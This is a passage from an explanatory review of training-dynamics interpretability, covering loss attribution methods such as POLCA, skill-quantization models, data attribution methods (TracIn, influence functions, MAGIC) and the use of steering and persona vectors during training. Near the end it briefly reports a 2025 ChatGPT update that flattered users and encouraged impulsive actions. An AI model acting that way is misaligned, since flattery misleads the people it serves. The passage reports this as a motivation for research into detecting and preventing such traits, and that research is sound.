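$$\text{share}=g\,m+\tfrac12\,c\,m^2$$

Here *m* is how far the parameters moved along the direction, *g* is the slope of that token's loss at the start, and *c* is the curvature of that loss. The second term corrects for the change in slope along the way. For the steep parameter *b* in the loss ½(*a*² + 9*b*²), which moved from 1 to −0.8, the share is −16.2 + 14.58 = −1.62, exactly the change in loss due to *b*.

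Measuring the curvature separately for every token would take too much computation, so Kangaslahti and colleagues scale the curvature for the whole dataset instead. If a token's slope changed 1.5 times as much between two checkpoints as the average slope did, they take its curvature to be 1.5 times the average. When this estimate works well, the share is close to the movement multiplied by the average of the token's slopes at the two checkpoints.

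The correction made little difference. Shares with and without it had a cosine similarity of 0.99987, where 1 means they are proportional. (The table that reports this appears to have its two column headings swapped.) The very small learning rate, 0.00001, may explain why curvature mattered much less than in the image classifiers that Lan and colleagues studied.

The researchers add up the shares over time to get a curve for each token along each direction. They then discard any direction along which the average loss rises over the whole run, because they want to study learning rather than oscillation. For each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose loss rises along it.

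Finally, a clustering program groups the remaining curves by shape and sets aside those that fit no group. It does this separately for each direction, so one token can belong to several clusters.

Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by finding the sharpest bend, using the same formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT. They call a cluster's breakthrough hidden if its average date falls after the overall loss has flattened.

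### Why the overall curve can stay smooth

Suppose a model learns 100 skills, starting a new one every 100 steps. Each skill takes 50 steps to learn and accounts for 1 per cent of the total fall in loss. On a plot of the whole run, the loss appears to fall steadily, although the loss curve for any one skill drops sharply.

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured this effect in a small network that learned 64 tasks. Each task was to say whether two particular bits in a string differed. The loss on each task dropped suddenly, but the drops came at different times, so the drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for a typical task.

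The same thing can happen within a single token. Predicting a verb may require the model to identify the subject, choose the tense and know the topic. If it learns these at different times, the loss on that verb falls in several stages, and with enough stages the decline looks gradual. POLCA therefore divides the loss by direction as well as by token. But gradual learning also produces smooth curves, so a smooth curve is not evidence of hidden breakthroughs.

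### The arithmetic test

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer that added three-digit numbers and always wrote four digits. For 457 + 268 it should write 0725, which requires carrying a 1 into the tens place and another into the hundreds place. The researchers knew which of the 5,000 output digits in their test set needed a carry, so they could check whether any cluster matched the skill of carrying.

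The table shows the purest cluster from each approach, meaning the one with the largest proportion of digits that needed a carry. It excludes clusters made up mainly of carries into the thousands place, which are easy to find because that digit is always 0 or 1.

| Curves used for clustering | Purity of best cluster | Proportion of carries it contained | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
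| Plain loss | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0 |
| LCA, 50 parameters | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| POLCA, checkpoints in random order | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| POLCA | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Clustering plain loss curves separated the digits by position but did not isolate those that need a carry. Its purity of 0.51 for carries was hardly better than chance, since with random digits about 45 per cent of tens digits and 49.5 per cent of hundreds digits need one. POLCA's best cluster consisted almost entirely of carries.

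Reporting only the best cluster favours POLCA over plain loss, because POLCA produces a set of clusters for each direction and plain loss produces only one set. But the next two POLCA clusters had purities of 0.95 and 0.90, so the best one was not a lucky exception. LCA and random directions are fairer comparisons because they also had 50 chances each.

The LCA comparison has a different weakness. Kangaslahti and colleagues used only the 50 parameters with the largest values at the end of training. A large parameter may have changed the loss very little, so other parameters might have produced purer clusters.

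Random directions did surprisingly well, with a purity of 0.90, so finding digits that need a carry doesn't depend much on choosing directions of high curvature. The researchers see this as encouraging for larger models, where finding those directions would take far more computation. The choice of directions matters much more for the claim about hidden breakthroughs, since only 3 per cent of clusters had them with random directions, compared with 36 per cent for the full method.

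The 36 per cent is also weaker evidence of sudden change than it seems, because the formula assigns a date even to smooth curves. The figure is only the share of clusters whose sharpest bend comes after step 1,000. The plotted curves are better evidence of suddenness, and some of them do change sharply while the plain loss stays smooth.

The formula can also date a drop in loss too late. Chen and colleagues applied it to scores that rise as a model improves. Applied as printed to a falling loss, it finds the end of a drop rather than the beginning. For example, if the loss is 1, 1, 0 and 0 at equal intervals, it selects the third point. A drop that began shortly before step 1,000 could therefore count as hidden.

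### Grammar in a Wikipedia model

For a more realistic test, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter transformer on about 115 million tokens of English Wikipedia and tracked its loss on 12,600 tokens. They discarded four of their 30 directions because the average loss rose along them.

Nobody has a complete list of the skills needed to predict Wikipedia, so the researchers labelled the clusters afterwards. A program tagged each token and the three before it with their parts of speech. A cluster got a simple label if one or two tags covered at least 70 per cent of its tokens at one of these four positions, for example if most of its tokens followed a punctuation mark. At least one cluster qualified along 22 of the remaining 26 directions. The researchers then refined the labels by hand, using each cluster's most common tokens and the ten examples closest to its centre.

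One cluster contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained appositives, noun phrases that rename what comes before them, such as "a mathematician" in "Ada Lovelace, a mathematician". Along the same direction, a third cluster contained similar noun phrases that were not appositives, such as items in a list. When the loss fell for one of these two clusters, it tended to rise for the other, which suggests the model was learning to tell them apart. Clusters of plain loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, continuing nouns made of several tokens, and showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

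These clusters are plausible, but the evidence for them is weaker than for arithmetic. The final labels depend partly on human judgement. Requiring each label to match the automatic tags leaves less room for judgement, but it also restricts the method to patterns that parts of speech can describe, so it would miss a cluster about chemistry or sarcasm. The researchers tried random directions only on arithmetic, where the random directions grouped carries almost as well as the chosen ones. Without the same comparison on Wikipedia, it is hard to tell how much the chosen directions contributed to the grammatical clusters.

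### When a drop along one direction is not an improvement

If *x* and *y* in the opening example had moved suddenly, a plot of the loss for *x* would have shown a breakthrough of 2, although the network's output had not changed. The plot for *y* would have shown an equal rise, but a filter that discarded rising curves would have removed it and left only the breakthrough.

POLCA would avoid the mistake in this case, because the direction of highest curvature is the one in which *x* and *y* rise together, and its share is zero. But POLCA's directions stay fixed while the curvature of a real network's loss changes during training, so two directions that affected the loss independently at one checkpoint may partly cancel at another.

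The filters remove many tokens that could reveal such cancelling. For each direction, they discard on average 47 per cent of the tokens in the arithmetic test and 53 per cent in the Wikipedia test, before the clustering program sets aside any more. A token whose loss rises along a direction is affected by it, although Kangaslahti and colleagues take the discarded proportions to mean that each direction is irrelevant to many tokens. These proportions resemble the near-even split between helping and hurting that Lan and colleagues found among parameters, but they don't show how much of the fall in the retained curves is offset elsewhere.

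POLCA also lacks LCA's check that the shares add up to the real change in loss. Fifty directions cover only a tiny part of a space with 9.5 million dimensions, so the parameters may move mainly along other directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues do not report how much of the total loss change the fifty directions account for.

*Recoverable but Not Stationary* (2026) covers a different setting, in which language models recovered skills that further training had made them forget. Four directions calculated from the gradient and curvature at the start captured only about 11 per cent of the movement during recovery, while the directions that training took in its first ten steps captured about 77 per cent. The comparison is uneven, since ten steps can supply more directions than four, but it suggests that researchers who want to follow learning should consider the path that training takes.

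Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that the directions of highest curvature often reflect oscillation. They hope to capture more lasting movement by adding perpendicular directions at later checkpoints and filtering out directions along which the loss rises. They also accept that one direction may mix several concepts, and that a skill may not develop along one fixed direction throughout training. They leave open which directions are best to use.

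A stronger test would be to block movement along the carrying direction and see whether the model still learned to carry. If it did, the direction would be useful for sorting digits but not necessary for the skill. The DOME experiments blocked similar directions in small ResNets, but not to test for a skill. Kangaslahti and colleagues did not run such a test or report whether other random seeds give the same clusters at similar times.

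Larger models would also need a version of the method that needs less compute. The arithmetic experiment calculated shares every 20 steps and the Wikipedia experiment every 200. Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of training, which would blur many of the events POLCA is meant to find.

### Skills as discrete units

The idea that smooth progress consists of many sudden steps is older than POLCA. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, used it to explain scaling laws. They suppose that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. It learns the most useful skills first. They also assume that the *k*-th most common skill is needed for a fraction of predictions

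$$p_k\propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

where α is a positive constant. If every skill lowers the loss by the same amount on the tokens that need it, the loss that remains after learning *n* skills is proportional to the combined frequency of all the missing ones. This gives

$$L_n-L_\infty\propto n^{-\alpha}$$

where *L*∞ is the loss of a network that has every skill. With α = 0.4, doubling the number of skills removes about 24 per cent of the excess loss. If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the tenth skill takes 25 times as long as the first and the hundredth about 630 times as long. Progress therefore slows down in a regular way even if each skill arrives suddenly.

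Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to match these assumptions. It has 500 tasks, each requiring the network to compute whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contain an odd number of ones. The frequencies of the tasks follow the power law. The loss on each task stayed flat and then dropped, while the average loss followed a power law. This shows that discrete skills can produce a scaling law, but not that they do so in language models.

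The evidence from language models was more mixed. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, some tokens became easy to predict at one particular size, but for most tokens, predictions improved at several sizes. They call the second kind polygenic, after traits that depend on many genes. They also used a model's gradients to group tokens that seem to need the same skill. POLCA is meant to handle polygenic tokens by clustering them again along each direction, so a verb could belong to one cluster for its tense and another for its subject.

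According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the model accurately predicts how fast the loss falls as networks get larger, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with more training steps. The inverse relation between frequency and learning time also makes sense only for SGD, not for Adam.

Minniti and colleagues add that frequency alone can't determine the order of learning. For example, a network can learn to calculate *x*⁸ more easily if it can already square numbers. They therefore estimate the time needed to learn a skill by dividing its difficulty, given what the network has already learned, by the skill's frequency. In one experiment, some tasks built on the results of simpler ones. The network learned the simpler tasks first when the harder ones were only slightly more common, but when the harder ones were five times as common, it learned most of those first, apparently by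 a more direct route. The mix of data can therefore change the order in which a model learns the same tasks.

They also developed their own method of finding skills through loss attribution. They estimate how much each layer's update lowers the loss on each predicted token, then look for groups of tokens that improve together. They tested the method on a transformer that had learned from 300 examples to write numbers in English words. They found 13 groups, and a simplified model built from these groups chose the same next token as the original 84.7 per cent of the time.

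The method puts each token either in a group or out of it, so it produces some of the discreteness itself. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the method on ordinary text. They also warn that a sudden improvement on a task may come from one new computation or from several that arrive together. A POLCA cluster may likewise reflect one computation or several.

### Evidence from larger models

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens as a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and used its midpoint as the time when the model learned that token. Many midpoints came early in training, and progressively fewer came later. In examples from three independent runs, the loss on the same token fell at similar times. Adding up the fitted curves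 recovered the smooth overall loss.

In the Wikipedia experiment, clusters of plain loss curves showed breakthroughs only very early in training. Wang and colleagues found later drops without dividing the loss by direction, perhaps because they looked at single tokens, or because their model trained on about 2,600 times as much text. Researchers may therefore not need POLCA to find late breakthroughs, although they would still need some way to tell which tokens share a skill. An S-shaped curve with an adjustable width can fit a fairly gradual fall as well as a sudden one, so a good fit doesn't prove that learning was sudden.

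Researchers can also choose the skills in advance. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, object that the quanta found by automatic methods often do not correspond to skills that people can interpret. They tested nine public models, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 small tasks at successive checkpoints. The models learned copying first, then simple changes to words and finding facts in a passage, and learned multistep arithmetic late. They usually learned simple operations before tasks that combined two or more of them.

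The models learned the skills in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, but only when the researchers counted a skill as learned once accuracy reached a fixed level, such as 80 per cent. When they used a fraction of each model's best score instead, the orders no longer agreed consistently. Almost any model takes a long time to reach 80 per cent on a difficult task, so the shared order may partly reflect difficulty. Even so, this is more direct evidence than POLCA has yet provided about when large models acquire particular skills, though only for skills on the list.

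Some internal changes look gradual. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) reports that probes for moral and emotional differences went from chance to their plateau within 1,000 steps when the difference depended on a single word, but improved gradually when they required information from several words. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), representations of numbers grew smoothly from the start of language training. Both studies measured what a model represents rather than its loss, so they do not directly contradict POLCA. But they count against the suggestion by Kangaslahti and colleagues that a model either knows a concept or doesn't, with little in between.

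A model can also make progress that does not yet affect the loss. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), probes detected intermediate steps of a calculation before the loss on the task had fallen. Removing individual features that represented these steps damaged performance. As long as such a feature does not affect the output, any method that divides up the loss will miss it. Loss attribution can therefore show when a skill begins to improve predictions, which may be well after the model started to learn it.

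It is also unclear what should count as one skill. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on chess games in which no check occurred. At their first check, these models' highest-ranked legal reply was the move played in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained normally. The models trained without checks had learned most of how to choose between legal replies to check without seeing an example.

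They were worse at recognising which replies were legal. In one test, Marosi and Antal used pairs of positions and the same two moves for each pair. Only the first move was legal in one position, and only the second in the other. The largest of these models preferred the legal move in both positions in 78 per cent of pairs, compared with at least 93 per cent for normally trained models.

In the quantization model, a network learns a skill only after seeing a certain number of examples of it, so a skill with no examples should never appear. A defender of the model could answer that replying to check consists of several smaller skills, most of which the network can also learn from other positions. That is reasonable, but it means that a skill with a familiar name may not be a single unit for the network. Methods such as POLCA, which group examples before anyone names a skill, could help find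 the smaller units if their clusters are stable across training runs.

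## Can a change in loss be traced to training examples?

Loss change allocation (LCA) and POLCA divide the parameters' movement by parameter or by direction. Researchers can also divide it by training example, because the gradient used in each update combines the gradients of the examples in the minibatch.

Suppose a network has two parameters, the learning rate is 0.1, and a minibatch contains two examples with gradients (2, −1) and (−1, 3). To keep the numbers simple, the update uses the sum of these gradients rather than their average. The first example then moves the parameters by (−0.2, +0.1) and the second by (+0.1, −0.3). If the gradient of the loss on some test example is (3, 1), slope times movement gives these shares of the change in the test loss:

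| | First parameter | Second parameter | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| Second example | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| Sum | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The bottom row divides the change in loss among the parameters to first order, as LCA does. The right-hand column is a form of data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's loss or output on some other example. Both add up to −0.5, but neither shows every effect. The second example's share in the column is zero, although it moved both parameters, because its two effects on the loss cancelled. The row doesn't show that the first parameter would have reduced the loss twice as much without the second example.

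The division is this simple only for plain SGD. With momentum, an example's gradient also contributes to later updates. With Adam, the size of each parameter's step depends jointly on recent gradients, so no part of the movement comes from one example alone.

### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, built a method called TracIn on this idea. In its ideal form, training uses one example at a time, and each example gets credit for the change in test loss that its own updates caused. The credits add up exactly to the total fall in the test loss. Real training uses minibatches, and nobody wants to choose every test example before training starts, so the practical version multiplies gradients at saved checkpoints:

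$$\text{TracInCP}(z,z')=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z)\cdot\nabla\ell(\theta_{t_i},z')$$

Here *z* is a training example, *z*′ is a test example, and η*ᵢ* is the learning rate in the period before checkpoint *i*. The sign is the opposite of LCA's, so a positive score means the example lowered the test loss. With the gradients in the table, the first example scores 0.1 × (2 × 3 − 1 × 1) = 0.5 and the second scores 0.

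The formula treats each example as if training had used it at every checkpoint. Barez and colleagues warn that using only a selection of checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. In a small MNIST classifier, scores from a single checkpoint midway through training agreed better with a step-by-step calculation than scores from the final checkpoint, because gradients are small once the loss has flattened.

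Pruthi and colleagues tested whether TracIn could find wrong labels. They relabelled 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training photographs with the wrong class to which a trained model gave the highest probability, then ranked all the photographs by their influence on their own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two rival methods. The ranking is useful for cleaning data, but the experiment tests only whether odd examples get high scores, not whether one example's score predicts its effect on another.

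They also compared the estimated change in test loss at each step of the MNIST run with the real change, and found a correlation of 0.978. But estimates can correlate closely with the real changes and still all be too large, and Lan and colleagues found that first-order shares can add up to many times the real fall in the loss.

### Influence functions

TracIn divides up a fall in the loss that really happened. Often people want to know instead how the finished model would have differed without a certain example. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated this with a classic tool from statistics. An influence function gives the rate at which the test loss would change if training gave one example slightly more weight:

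$$\mathcal I(z,z')=-\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta,z)$$

The parameters θ̂ are those that minimise the average training loss, and *H* is the Hessian of that loss.

The inverse Hessian appears because the parameters have to settle at a new minimum. At the old minimum, the gradients of all the training examples cancel out. Giving one example extra weight means they no longer cancel, so the parameters move until the other gradients have changed enough to compensate. The less the loss curves in a given direction, the further the parameters have to move, because the gradients change more slowly in that direction.

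For instance, in the one-parameter model with two training examples, the average loss is lowest at *w* = 2.6, where the two examples' gradients are −3.2 and +3.2 and the curvature of the average loss is 5. Giving the first example a small extra weight ε adds a gradient of −3.2ε, so *w* rises by 3.2ε ÷ 5 = 0.64ε. Removing one of the two examples corresponds to ε = −½.

| Example removed | Estimated new *w* | Real new *w* |
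|---|---|---|
| First (input 2, output 6) | 2.28 | 1 |
| Second (input 1, output 1) | 2.92 | 3 |

The first estimate is poor because the formula assumes the curvature stays the same when an example is removed, but the first example supplied most of the curvature. Removing one example among thousands usually changes the curvature much less.

Koh and Liang avoid building a large network's full Hessian because they need only the product of its inverse and the test example's gradient. They calculate this product once, then multiply it by the gradient of each training example. They can find the product by turning the calculation into a minimisation problem for a standard solver. They can also start with the test gradient, *v*, and repeatedly replace the current estimate *x* with *v* + (1 − *H*)*x*. If *H* is 0.5 and *v* is 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching the correct answer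 of 2. In a network, each round can use the curvature of a single randomly chosen example.

Koh and Liang tested their estimates by retraining an MNIST classifier with no hidden layers. They took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one test image and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The predicted changes in the test image's loss closely matched the actual changes. But the theory assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, which is true of that classifier but rarely of a deep network.

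A later approximation called EK-FAC treats each layer separately and uses the Fisher information to estimate the curvature. Researchers have used it to trace behaviours of large language models to training data. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which such estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data.

### Retraining as a test

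The standard test of a data attribution method is to remove some training examples, train again and compare the new loss with the method's prediction. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) remove a random 1 per cent of the training data, retrain with everything else unchanged, and record the loss on a test example. They repeat this with many random subsets, then calculate the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. The score is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than chance. Since only the order counts, a method can score 1 even if it predicts changes ten times too large.

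Older methods did badly on this test. Their predictions scored about 0.25 for a CIFAR-10 classifier and were no better than guessing for Gemma-2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, also called MAGIC, scored 0.96 and 0.97, and it predicted the size of the losses as well as their order.

MAGIC calculates the exact rate at which the final test loss changes with the weight of each training example. It does this by working backwards through every update of the training run, and so takes account of how a small change at one step alters all the later steps. For plain gradient descent on one parameter, each later step multiplies the change by

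$$1-\eta\times\text{curvature}$$

With a learning rate of 0.05 and a curvature of 8, this factor is 0.6, and less than 1 per cent of the change remains after ten steps. With a curvature of 0.1, the factor is 0.995, and about 95 per cent remains. TracIn does not account for this fading, because it measures an example's effect only at the moment of the update.

MAGIC works backwards through training, so it needs the parameters at every step, but storing them all would take too much space. It uses an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) that saves only some states and reruns the training between them. At one setting, a run of 10,000 steps would need three passes through training and storage for roughly 200 states.

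In practice, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it repeats this for every test example. For a single test example, it is 20 to 100 times faster than EK-FAC or a similar method called TRAK, but those two methods need little extra computation for each added test example.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share the computation across test examples. One backward pass can handle a weighted mixture of many test examples, so they chose a few mixtures and used the results to estimate scores for every example. The table gives their scores for 500 test examples, with 1 per cent of the data removed.

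| Backward passes | CIFAR-10 classifier | Language model, 92 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

These were the best results of any practical method tested with the same resources, but a tenfold reduction in resources lost more than half of the accuracy.

### From fine-tuning to whole training runs

Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, adjusting only a small number of added parameters. Chen and colleagues also started their language model from a trained checkpoint. Fine-tuning is short and starts from a network that already works, which makes the effects of individual examples easier to follow.

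Even so, the details of training can make the estimates inaccurate. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) left one example out of one update, continued training as before, and compared the change in loss with the prediction. Many methods use formulas derived for SGD even if the model was trained with AdamW. When Deng and colleagues derived the formulas for AdamW instead, the correlation between predicted and actual changes rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for a small GPT-2 model. For Llama 3.2-1B, a billion-parameter model from Meta, it rose from 0.33 to 0.67 at a very low learning rate. At a learning rate 12 times as high, the correlation with the new formulas was only 0.28. The error grows with the learning rate and with the amount of training that follows the example, so early examples in a long run are the hardest to assess.

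*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to language models trained from scratch on equal parts web text and arithmetic in four formats. The training problems included single operations, as well as multiplication followed by addition. The test problems required addition followed by multiplication.

The calculation failed for an 86-million-parameter model. As it went backwards through 30,518 steps, the numbers grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. Even the lower rate multiplies a number by about 10⁵³ over the whole run, and the standard 32-bit format can't hold numbers much above 10³⁸, so nearly 45 per cent of the scores came out as infinite or undefined. When Lee and colleagues capped the growth, all the scores were finite, but the scores predicted the results of retraining little better than chance, at 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs.

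MAGIC worked far better over shorter stretches of training. Lee and colleagues tested it on a model with 152 million parameters, using four windows of 100 steps placed before, during and after the model learned the skill. It scored at least 0.86 in all four and at least 0.99 in three. Multiplying gradients at a single checkpoint, as TracIn does at each of its checkpoints, scored close to zero on the same retraining tests. At 86 million parameters, MAGIC's score also fell to about zero when the window was extended to 400 steps, although the smaller minibatches used in the longer windows may have contributed.

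### Which words lie behind an answer?

Retraining most language models takes too much compute, so researchers sometimes plant facts whose source they know. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts. Some were about the value that a new function always returns. Others were rules for sorting objects, such as which queue a stalled vehicle belongs in. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents the researchers supplied.

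They found that a document's influence on the right answer came mostly from a few tokens, the ones that expressed the fact. Standard methods average over the whole document, and this buries the important tokens among the rest. The usual loss makes the problem worse. If the model gives a token probability *p*, then

$$\nabla\big[-\log p\big]=(1-p)\;\nabla\Big[-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\Big]$$

Once the model has learned a fact and predicts its key token with probability 0.99, the factor 1 − *p* multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. The tokens the model has learned best therefore contribute almost nothing to the score.

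Yu and colleagues switched to the loss on the right and averaged only the ten highest token scores in each document. In one test, 50 documents supported each fact. Ranking documents by a simple product of gradients had put almost none of those 50 in the top 50, but with both changes the top 50 included all of them.

Without these changes, repetition made sources harder to find. When the number of documents supporting each fact rose from 1 to 50, the proportion recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC. A keyword search did well throughout because it could match the invented names in the sources.

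We can know which documents contain a fact without knowing how much each one helped the model learn it. If 50 documents support the fact, the model may have learned it from the first ten. Yu and colleagues also used retraining on a separate benchmark, where the new loss improved the predictions of all three methods they tested. But the model learned the invented facts during fine-tuning, so the result may not hold for knowledge learned from trillions of tokens of pretraining text.

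### Other runs, other orders, other data

Two models trained on the same data still differ if they start from different random weights or go through the data in a different order, and no method can predict that variation from the data. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore keep the starting weights and the order fixed, and predict the outcome of that particular run. This makes near-perfect scores possible, but the scores measure accuracy only for those starting weights and that order. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with a different seed, minibatch size or optimiser, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Someone deciding whether to use a document in the next model would need to do many training runs and average the results.

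Rankings of broad kinds of data carried over much better. Two of the four arithmetic formats (worked examples and simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176) were 2.1 to 2.6 times as common among the most influential blocks as in the data overall, and this pattern also appeared in the altered runs.

The effect of an example also changes as training continues. Speck and Shepard (2026) measured this in *Learned, Then Lost* by training 32 models with 124 million parameters each, in matched sets that were identical up to step 199. At step 200 they put a 194-token passage into one of the 256 texts in the minibatch and never repeated it. One version of the passage was about a real person and another about an invented one.

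Fifty steps later, models that had seen a passage predicted it better than models that had seen the other one. Their loss was about 0.04 lower per token, which corresponds to giving each correct token about 4 per cent more probability. This difference appeared with all eight random seeds for both passages, but by the end of training Speck and Shepard could no longer detect it. For the invented person, their test was sensitive enough to show that the effect had shrunk. For the real person, it could reliably detect only differences of 0.079 or more, so it might have missed an effect that had not shrunk at all.

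An ideal version of TracIn would still attribute the early improvement to the passage and its reversal to later examples. The passage's score, like a parameter's share of the loss change in LCA, would not show how the finished model would differ if the passage had been left out of training.

A model's earlier training can matter as much as its current training. Lee and colleagues gave two 86-million-parameter models the same 800 steps of arithmetic training. The model first trained on computer code then solved 130 of 200 test problems, while the one first trained on web text solved 26. Attribution that covers only the arithmetic steps would miss the code's effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) adds that the examples that most influenced a model in the past are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

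Adding up scores for single examples can also mislead. Suppose two documents state the same fact and the model needs only one of them. Removing either one doesn't change the loss, but removing both raises it by 1. Each document's score is correctly zero, so the sum misses the pair's effect. Pruthi and colleagues consider this a weakness of influence functions, whereas their own method, TracIn, gives both documents credit. *GRASP* (2026) instead tries to predict the effect of keeping or removing a whole group of examples.

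MAGIC adds up the scores of individual examples, so its predictions should get worse as more data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, its performance score fell from 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed to 0.78 with 5 per cent. The score did not fall in this way for their fine-tuned language model, so the size of the problem depends on the model and the training.

Lee and colleagues went back to a checkpoint at which the 152-million-parameter model had just begun to solve the test problems. They continued training from there several times, each time leaving out one kind of arithmetic data. For comparison, they also removed the same number of blocks at random.

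| Data removed | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Simple facts | 126 |
| Programs that carry out the steps | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The model never learned the skill without worked examples. Yet the worked examples' individual scores in the 100-step windows averaged close to zero, because about as many of them were among the most harmful blocks as among the most helpful. Adding up those scores would have led someone to expect the worked examples to make almost no difference. The worked examples were also the only data in the test's format, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to set out an answer.

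## Can analysis during training be used to change what a model learns?

Lee and colleagues removed worked examples from the training data and trained again to find out what the examples contributed to an arithmetic skill. Developers who want to change a model's behaviour mostly work in a similar way. They train the model, test it, adjust the data or settings according to their best guess, and repeat. In Goodfire's essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (February 2026), the company's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, proposes using interpretability tools to replace much of this guessing. With this approach, which he calls intentional design, researchers would look at what a model is about to learn from each training example and choose which parts of that learning to keep.

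Testing a model after training catches only the faults that somebody thinks to test for. In April 2025 an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users and encourage impulsive actions. According to Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt "off", but the company had few ways to trace that impression to a specific change inside the model.

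### Working with gradient descent

McGrath gives the example of a text in which a model does basic maths while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts would improve the model's maths, but it would also make the model talk like a pirate all the time. To separate the two lessons, Goodfire gave each sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature a score:

$$s_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_j(t)\;d_j\cdot\nabla_{h_t}L$$

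Here *f*ⱼ(*t*) is the activation of feature *j* on token *t*, *d*ⱼ is the feature's direction, and the last term is the gradient of the loss with respect to the residual stream. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on one token, and the product of its direction and the gradient is −0.1. Its score is −0.2, so making the feature 10 per cent stronger would lower the loss by about 0.02, and training will tend to strengthen it. In the pirate text, the features with large scores included some for pirate speech and some for encouraging language, which is unrelated to maths.

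This method, which McGrath calls "somewhat hacky", is a simple form of loss attribution that uses features in place of parameters. Like the first-order version of loss change allocation (LCA), it ignores curvature. It also estimates how a stronger feature would affect the loss, which is not quite the same as how the next update will affect the feature.

McGrath says that removing the pirate directions from every gradient, a technique known as projecting them out, eventually fails. Pirate speech still lowers the loss on the training texts, so the model learns another way to produce it. The earlier example of two parameters that do the same job, with the loss ½(*a* + *b* − 2)², shows why. If *b* is held fixed, training can still bring the loss to zero by changing *a* alone. A large network has many such alternatives, so McGrath recommends methods that don't work against gradient descent.

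One such method is to add the unwanted trait by steering the model during training. Suppose a parameter *w* controls how strongly a model talks like a pirate, and the data favour a strength of 2, so the loss is ½(*w* − 2)². Ordinary training moves *w* from 0 to 2. If researchers steer the model to add 2 to the trait's strength, the loss becomes ½(*w* + 2 − 2)². This is lowest when *w* is 0, so training doesn't change *w*, and the model doesn't talk like a pirate once the steering stops. Steering the other way strengthens a trait. If the researchers subtract 1 during training, *w* rises to 3.

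Researchers at Anthropic used this approach in their 2025 work on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to find one. Given a plain-language description of the trait, an automatic procedure collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't. The vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups. Developers can subtract it while the model is in use, or add it during training to make the model less likely to acquire the trait.

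They can also use the vector to flag training data. If the responses in a dataset lie unusually far along the sycophancy vector, training on them will probably make the model more sycophantic. Both uses require someone to specify the trait first.

### Reducing hallucinations

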